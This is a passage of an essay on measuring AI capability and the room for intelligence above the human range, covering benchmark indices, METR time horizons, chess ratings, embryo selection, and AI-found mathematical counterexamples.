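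Some abilities may also lag because few benchmarks test them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new benchmark in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggested that, as of July 2026, AI systems still had trouble learning from experience.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number captures most of the differences between models, that number is worth tracking over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and the best models now get nearly everything right on the older ones.

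The index instead uses item response theory, as the W scale does for schoolchildren. Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 90%. On a harder benchmark, B gets 50% and model C gets 90%. In the simplest version of the theory, C is as far above B as B is above A, so we can compare A with C even though they never took the same test. Researchers can repeat this step to extend the scale to models for which the first benchmark is far too easy.

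This works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability. If the first tested history and the second tested programming, C might know less history than A. Zhu points out that the method behind the index assumes a single dimension. The general factor makes this a reasonable approximation, but the index alone can't test the assumption. The choice of benchmarks also matters, and Epoch AI planned to let users choose their own subset.

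Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Unlike IQs, these scores don't indicate a rank among people. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a margin of error of about three points. Epoch AI says an 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview.

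### How long a task a model can finish

The nonprofit METR uses a unit that is easier to understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that a model can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

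Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The figures come from METR's data as of October 2026, though METR's last logged update was in May. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

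Although an hour is a real unit, a horizon twice as long doesn't mean twice the ability, just as a digit span of 79 didn't mean eleven times the memory. The measure relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. It also depends on the selection of tasks, which come mainly from software engineering and research, as METR (2026) stresses in describing a new, larger set. A model with a five-hour horizon for programming could have a very different one for planning a wedding.

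METR is also running out of difficult tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2025), and by January 2026 even the larger set contained few that the latest models couldn't do. METR can add longer tasks, but it can't practically time people on a task that would take ten years, and a task that no person can finish has no human completion time.

### Scales without a top

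Neither the general factor nor these measures can show how far ability could rise. The general factor, like g in people, reflects only differences between test-takers. Rising scores on the Epoch index show that models have improved, and rising time horizons show that they can finish longer tasks. The formulas for both scales set no maximum, but this doesn't show that ability has no limit.

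## How wide the human range is and what lies above it

A scale with no upper limit doesn't settle how far above people a mind could get. Many arguments about this start from the human range, the span of performance from the least to the most able people on a task. If Einstein's brain differed only slightly from an average physicist's, another small difference might produce a mind well beyond his, but if the difference was enormous, progress beyond Einstein might be slow and expensive.

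### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence represents differences in brain design, so it places the village idiot close to Einstein and far from the chimpanzee. *My Childhood Role Model* adds that even Einstein used his brain inefficiently, because it had evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. People have trillions of synapses but need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 a month, far more than anyone achieves.

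Similar designs can still perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by the AI progress research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. The best runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. In one year of the Putnam, a student mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

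Simple capacities vary much less. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, who later devised the Wechsler IQ tests, compared people near the top and bottom of groups of a thousand. On measures with a true zero, such as running speed and memory span, he found that the higher value was seldom much more than three times the lower.

Shockley's explanation reconciles these findings. He thought that publishing a paper requires about eight things, such as choosing a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop. If output is the product of a researcher's abilities at all eight, someone who is 50% better at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. People could therefore have fairly similar brains and still differ enormously in what they achieve. A machine that was 50% better than Einstein at all eight would have the same advantage over him.

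### Decades in chess, three years with photographs

AI Impacts also measured the human range by how long machines took to cross it.

| Task | Machines reached beginner level | Machines matched or passed the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

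AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing with a 1957 program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800, a beginner's level, without citing a source. It ends the crossing in the year a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list, on which the best program of 1984 was rated 1631, and finds that programs overtook the best human players in 2005.

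The draughts dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) found discrepancies in the historical accounts. The end point is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because he had cancer. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) could establish only that programs had reached beginner level by 1987.

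The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection in which each picture belongs to a named category. The person or program labelling a picture gets five guesses at its category. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), the beginners were five people with error rates between 11% and 26%. The standard for a trained human was 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had practised. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. However, nobody trains from childhood to label photographs, as some people do to play chess, so the best possible human might do far better than 5.1%. The range looks narrow partly because hardly anyone has tried to reach the top of it.

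*AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some other tasks it is hard to say when programs passed beginners, because developers test those programs only against experts.

Crossing times also depend on how fast a technology improves, and general AI might improve differently from chess programs. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimates that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points, while doubling the size of a human brain might add 300. The brain estimate starts from a standard deviation in brain size of about 10%, which makes a doubling about seven standard deviations. With a correlation of a third between brain size and intelligence, that predicts a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which Grace converts to 300 points. Grace admits the correlations are problematic. They come from people whose brains differ in size by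 perhaps a third, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a brain twice the normal size.

### Why similar brains differ so much

AI Impacts suggests that much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them slowly, so everybody carries some. Breaking a random part can easily make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. The gap between an average person and Einstein may therefore reflect how much damage ordinary brains carry, and provide very little evidence about how hard it would be to improve on Einstein's brain.

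In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander says he found Yudkowsky's chart convincing until he saw the chess data. Mutations explain why people vary, but he still wanted to know why that variation should be large compared with the distance from a mouse to a person.

One of Alexander's suggestions is that human brains may have to imitate a chess computer with circuits that evolved for other purposes, and that some brains may do this much better than others. He compares this to a girl whose powerful computer has been locked so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second. But driving relies on abilities that brains did evolve, such as recognising objects and judging movement, and Alexander thought self-driving cars had also spent years between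 the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considers whether Hofstadter was right to put Einstein far off to the right. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot would be well above the chimpanzee, yet most of the scale would lie within the human range. Weight follows a similar pattern, since the heaviest whales differ from one another by more than an elephant differs from a bacterium.

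These scores are invented, and the measurements Alexander finds can't settle the matter. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The spread among the men is almost as large as the gap between their smallest brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence in people, so it is a poor unit for the chart.

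### Language models and the chart

In 2025 a commentator on X wrote that the tiny gap on Yudkowsky's chart was completely wrong, because language models were taking years to cross it. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

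Other people disagreed about what the chart had predicted. Some had always read it as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, which the speed of progress can't measure. Others remembered forecasts from the same circle that an AI would go from useless to overwhelming within weeks or even hours, and those forecasts make little sense unless an AI would cross the human range very quickly.

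Some defenders of the chart blamed the training method. Language models learn from human writing, and the internet is full of ordinary writing but has very little by people like Einstein, so an ordinary level is easy to reach. Others thought the models' huge store of knowledge was making up for weak reasoning. A model that knows more than any professor but reasons worse than a student may look average overall for a long time.

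In early 2023 ChatGPT could not work out the name of Sebastian's children's father, and in 2026 AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics. That took about three years, far longer than a few weeks but much shorter than the 49 years in chess. Other abilities, such as learning from experience, have improved more slowly. The chart was a bad guide to timing if it was meant to show a climb of a few weeks, but none of this shows how much room there is on its right, above the human range.

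### From the champion to the best engine

Chess is one of the few areas in which machines have had 20 years to move beyond the best people, and it has a scale that covers both. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%.

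Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the ratings of about 200,000 players listed by FIDE, the international chess federation. The median player was rated 1713 and the median grandmaster 2484. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that Magnus Carlsen still led the list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Stockfish, which is free to download, is one of the strongest chess programs. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, rates its latest version at 3905.

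| Player | Rating | Expected score against the next player down the table |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 0.5% |
| Median FIDE-rated player | 1713 | 1.2% |
| Median grandmaster | 2484 | 14% |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2804 | 0.2%, if the two scales matched |
| Stockfish 19 | 3905 | |

The gap from the median player to Carlsen is 1,091 points, and the gap from Carlsen to Stockfish appears to be 1,101. On these figures, Stockfish is roughly as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above an ordinary club player. The median is too high for players in general, because FIDE's list excludes ratings below 1400 and leaves out most casual players. Counting from a beginner, the human range covers about 2,000 points, nearly twice the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

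But the two scales don't match. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any predictions for games between engines. Pohl chose 3905 for Stockfish 19 and calculated the other engines' ratings from that. He calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the previous version, Stockfish 18, at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists use shuffled starting positions, but the engines and conditions differ. On the human scale, Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) argues that flaws in the system have been lowering ratings above 2000 without any loss of skill.

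Games between people and engines could link the two rating scales, but we would learn almost nothing from them now. If Carlsen lost 100 games in a row to Stockfish, the result would fit a gap of 1,100 points, and a gap of 2,000 even better. We can be sure that the best engine is far stronger than the best human, but we don't know how large the gap is.

### Why a bounded game may mislead

Chess has a limited number of positions, so there is a best possible way to play it. The same is true of draughts, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and worked out how to achieve it from the starting position. A superintelligence couldn't beat that strategy, and could improve on it only by setting better traps for weaker players.

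Engines may be close to the limit in chess. The best ones normally draw most of their games, so Pohl starts them from openings that give White an advantage. In 27,000 test games, White won 36.4%, Black won 40 games, and the rest were draws. The engines almost never made a mistake bad enough to lose from the better side. They are still improving. The Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points for version 19, enough to score 56% against version 18. But Pohl's choice of openings affects such figures, because more balanced openings would produce more draws and smaller rating gaps.

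Rating gaps shrink as players approach perfect play. Suppose a perfect player beats Stockfish in 2% of games and draws the rest. That is a score of 51%, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 rating points. The lead is small because chess offers no way to show more ability, so it isn't evidence that there is almost nothing above Stockfish.

The best human chess players were nowhere near the limit of a game that people had studied for centuries. Chess has a limit because no one can improve on the best possible move. Science and engineering have no comparable final score, since someone who has cured one disease can go on to another. We therefore can't use chess to infer where the limit is in a subject that keeps producing new problems.

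Chess also makes superior skill look more decisive than it often is, because both sides start with equal pieces and full knowledge of the position. Carlsen would beat any engine that had to start without its queen, and people outside chess seldom compete on equal terms.

### Breeding beyond the original range

Selective breeding provides a different argument that human intelligence could go much higher. Plant and animal breeders have moved many traits far outside the range of the populations they started with. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for oil, planting seed from the oiliest ears of each generation. The original maize was about 5% oil, and after a century the selected line was about 20%. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a breed of chicken unchanged since 1957 alongside a commercial breed from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks the old breed weighed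 0.9 kilograms and the new one 4.2.

Breeders predict the effect of one generation with a short equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritability (counting only genetic effects that add up), and R is how far their offspring exceed the average. If the parents were 15 IQ points above average and h² were 0.5, their children would average 7.5 points above it. The next round would select parents from among those children. After enough rounds, selection brings together helpful variants that no individual in the first generation had in combination.

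People have a lot of unused variation of this sort. In the simple model with 1,000 variants that affect IQ equally, an average person has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible helpful copies, and the luckiest of eight billion people would have about 1,143. That person would still lack more than 850 copies, which at roughly half a point each would add over 400 IQ points. Hsu's estimate of 100 standard deviations comes from the same reasoning with more variants.

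Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made more cautious estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They considered parents who create several embryos by IVF and implant the one with the best genetic prospects. The standard deviation among embryos from the same parents would be about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points on average (1.54 × 7.5).

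| Method | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for five generations | up to 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for ten generations | up to 130 |

Repeating embryo selection over several generations would raise IQ much more than choosing from a larger batch of embryos, where the returns diminish quickly. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, several generations might take only a few years. These gains depend on reading the relevant genetic effects accurately, which scientists can't do. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that, with the polygenic scores of that time, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 IQ points.

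If a human brain with a better combination of existing genetic variants would be more intelligent than anyone alive, then even the most intelligent living person is below the limit for human brains. The argument doesn't depend on anyone trying to create such a person.

### Trade-offs and effects that stop adding up

The main objection is that selection for intelligence might do harm, as selection for growth did in chickens. Fast-growing breeds often have trouble walking and are prone to heart failure, because breeders enlarged their muscles more than the rest of the body could support. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head barely fits through the birth canal. If cleverer brains could evolve easily and helped people survive, they should perhaps have evolved already.

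Bostrom and Anders Sandberg answered this challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Some disadvantages that mattered to our ancestors matter much less now. A brain that needed 20% more food might have been fatal in a famine, but today its owner would only need to eat a little more. Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more descendants, which is different from favoring the ability to understand physics.

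Some traits can increase without serious drawbacks. Kenneth Weber selected fruit flies for flying against the wind in a tunnel, and over 100 generations their speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres a second with little loss of fitness. In people, Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with longer life and a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, though also with a higher risk of autism. The human results concern small differences within the normal range, so they don't show what would happen to someone who had nearly all the helpful variants at once.

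Racehorses may be a warning that performance is hard to keep improving. Breeders have selected them for speed for centuries, but Mark Denny (2008) found that winning speeds in the major American races had levelled off by the 1970s. However, Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson (2015) found that British racehorses were still getting faster, mostly over short distances. A horse's speed depends on its legs, lungs and heart together, so improving only one of them can't help much. Thinking may depend on several parts of the brain in the same way.

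Effects that add up among ordinary people could also stop doing so further out. Suppose that variants with a combined value of x points really raise ability by

100 × (1 − e^(−x/100))

For x = 15, the real gain is 13.9, so the effects seem to add up almost exactly. For x = 400, the real gain is only 98. Shulman and Bostrom allow for such diminishing returns and still put the eventual limit between 100 and 300 points above average. Scores in that range have no definite meaning, but even 100 points above average is higher than anyone now living would score.

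The mutation theory suggests that the limit is lower. If most helpful variants are undamaged versions of genes, collecting them all would produce a brain without faults, and further selection would need new mutations. The maize and the flies show that undamaged or rearranged versions of existing genes can change a trait a great deal, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence, which depends on far more parts working together than the oil content of a kernel does.

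I think the argument makes it likely that people much more able than anyone alive are biologically possible, but it doesn't support a figure like an IQ of 1,000. Whatever the limit for brains is, machines aren't constrained by the size of the birth canal or a power supply of 20 watts.

### Grandmasters as pupils

People may or may not be able to understand what minds above the human level would discover, but chess players already learn from engines that play better than they do. AI Impacts suggests that the record human rating, Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, is probably higher than it would have been without engines to study. Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero.

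Lisa Schut and colleagues tested such learning directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in its network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They treated these patterns as concepts, kept the ones that an earlier, weaker version could learn from examples, and removed any that seemed to be present already in human games.

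Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the solutions than before. Some of the concepts, such as giving up material or making a quiet move for an advantage that would appear much later, went against normal principles.

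This supports Deutsch a little. A program with no human teachers had found ideas new to the best players in the world, and some of those players learned them from a few examples. But only four players took part, and no comparison group practised without seeing the solutions. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show whether people could learn those discarded concepts, which matter most to the dispute about reach.

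The grandmasters may not have understood the concepts in Deutsch's sense either. His claim is about explanations, and AlphaZero gave them none. They learned to choose better moves, as an apprentice can learn to judge dough by feel.

### Mathematics that machines found first

Mathematics is a better test because a proof gives reasons for its conclusion. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side have five. Erdős found that for large n, a suitably scaled square grid has many such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

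The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, concerns formulas that move points around. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) bends the plane, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. Both maps are polynomial, meaning they use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first.

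By July 2026, a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, one computes the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which proves that the map has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

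This is a nearly pure case of the difference between reach and performance. A student who knows calculus can check the example, so it was always within human reach, but nobody found it for 87 years.

So far the mathematical results favour Deutsch's view. Experts have been able to check what the machines found and study why it works, and there is no important AI proof that mathematicians have tried for years and failed to understand. But these results are a weak test of his view, because mathematicians posed the questions and the models learned from human mathematics, so their answers used concepts that people already had. A machine that invented its own branch of mathematics would be a harder test.

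Checking a proof is also easier than understanding it. A person can confirm that a counterexample works without any idea how someone would think of it. Turning a correct result into something people can explain and use takes extra work, which can be called "digestion". If machines produce results faster than people can digest them, a growing share of mathematics will be beyond human understanding in practice. Deutsch could still correctly say that people could, in principle, understand any of these results.

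### Limits that apply to every mind

A mind far above the human level would still face limits, and mathematicians can prove some of them. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed to play perfect chess on larger and larger boards grows exponentially with the width of the board. Faster computers help little when the time needed grows exponentially. If each added item doubles the time a search takes, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

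Such results put some problems out of reach for everyone, but they leave plenty of room for one mind to be much better than another. They are usually about the hardest cases or about perfect answers, and people seldom need either. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. The number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits, but they proved that theirs was the shortest without examining every one. Stockfish can beat Carlsen without playing perfect chess.

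Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way. In the weather, a tiny error in today's measurements grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every d days, the forecast lasts for about

d × log₂(largest acceptable error / error today)

No amount of intelligence can recover details that nobody measured, so the accuracy of measurements limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. If errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate would add five days to the forecast, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only fifteen. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that a tenfold improvement would add up to five days, and that day-to-day forecasts can't go much beyond two weeks.

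Someone who can't predict a chaotic system may still be able to control it. Pilots don't know what the air will do in ten minutes, but they keep the aeroplane level by making corrections as they go. A more capable mind could react faster and choose better moments to act, even if it couldn't forecast next month's weather.

The need for experiments may be the most important limit in practice. Suppose a fifth of the time in a research project goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and the rest goes on thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

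1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

times as fast. That is 3.6 times for s = 10, and never more than 5, however large s becomes. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless somebody finds an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the same evidence, and that even Einstein used his data very wastefully. A cleverer researcher can learn the same thing from fewer experiments. If one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated, testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Mixing drops from half the samples, testing the mixture and then repeatedly halving the group that contains the contaminated one takes at most ten. But each test has only two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish at most 512 cases, and no mind could be sure of finding the sample with nine.
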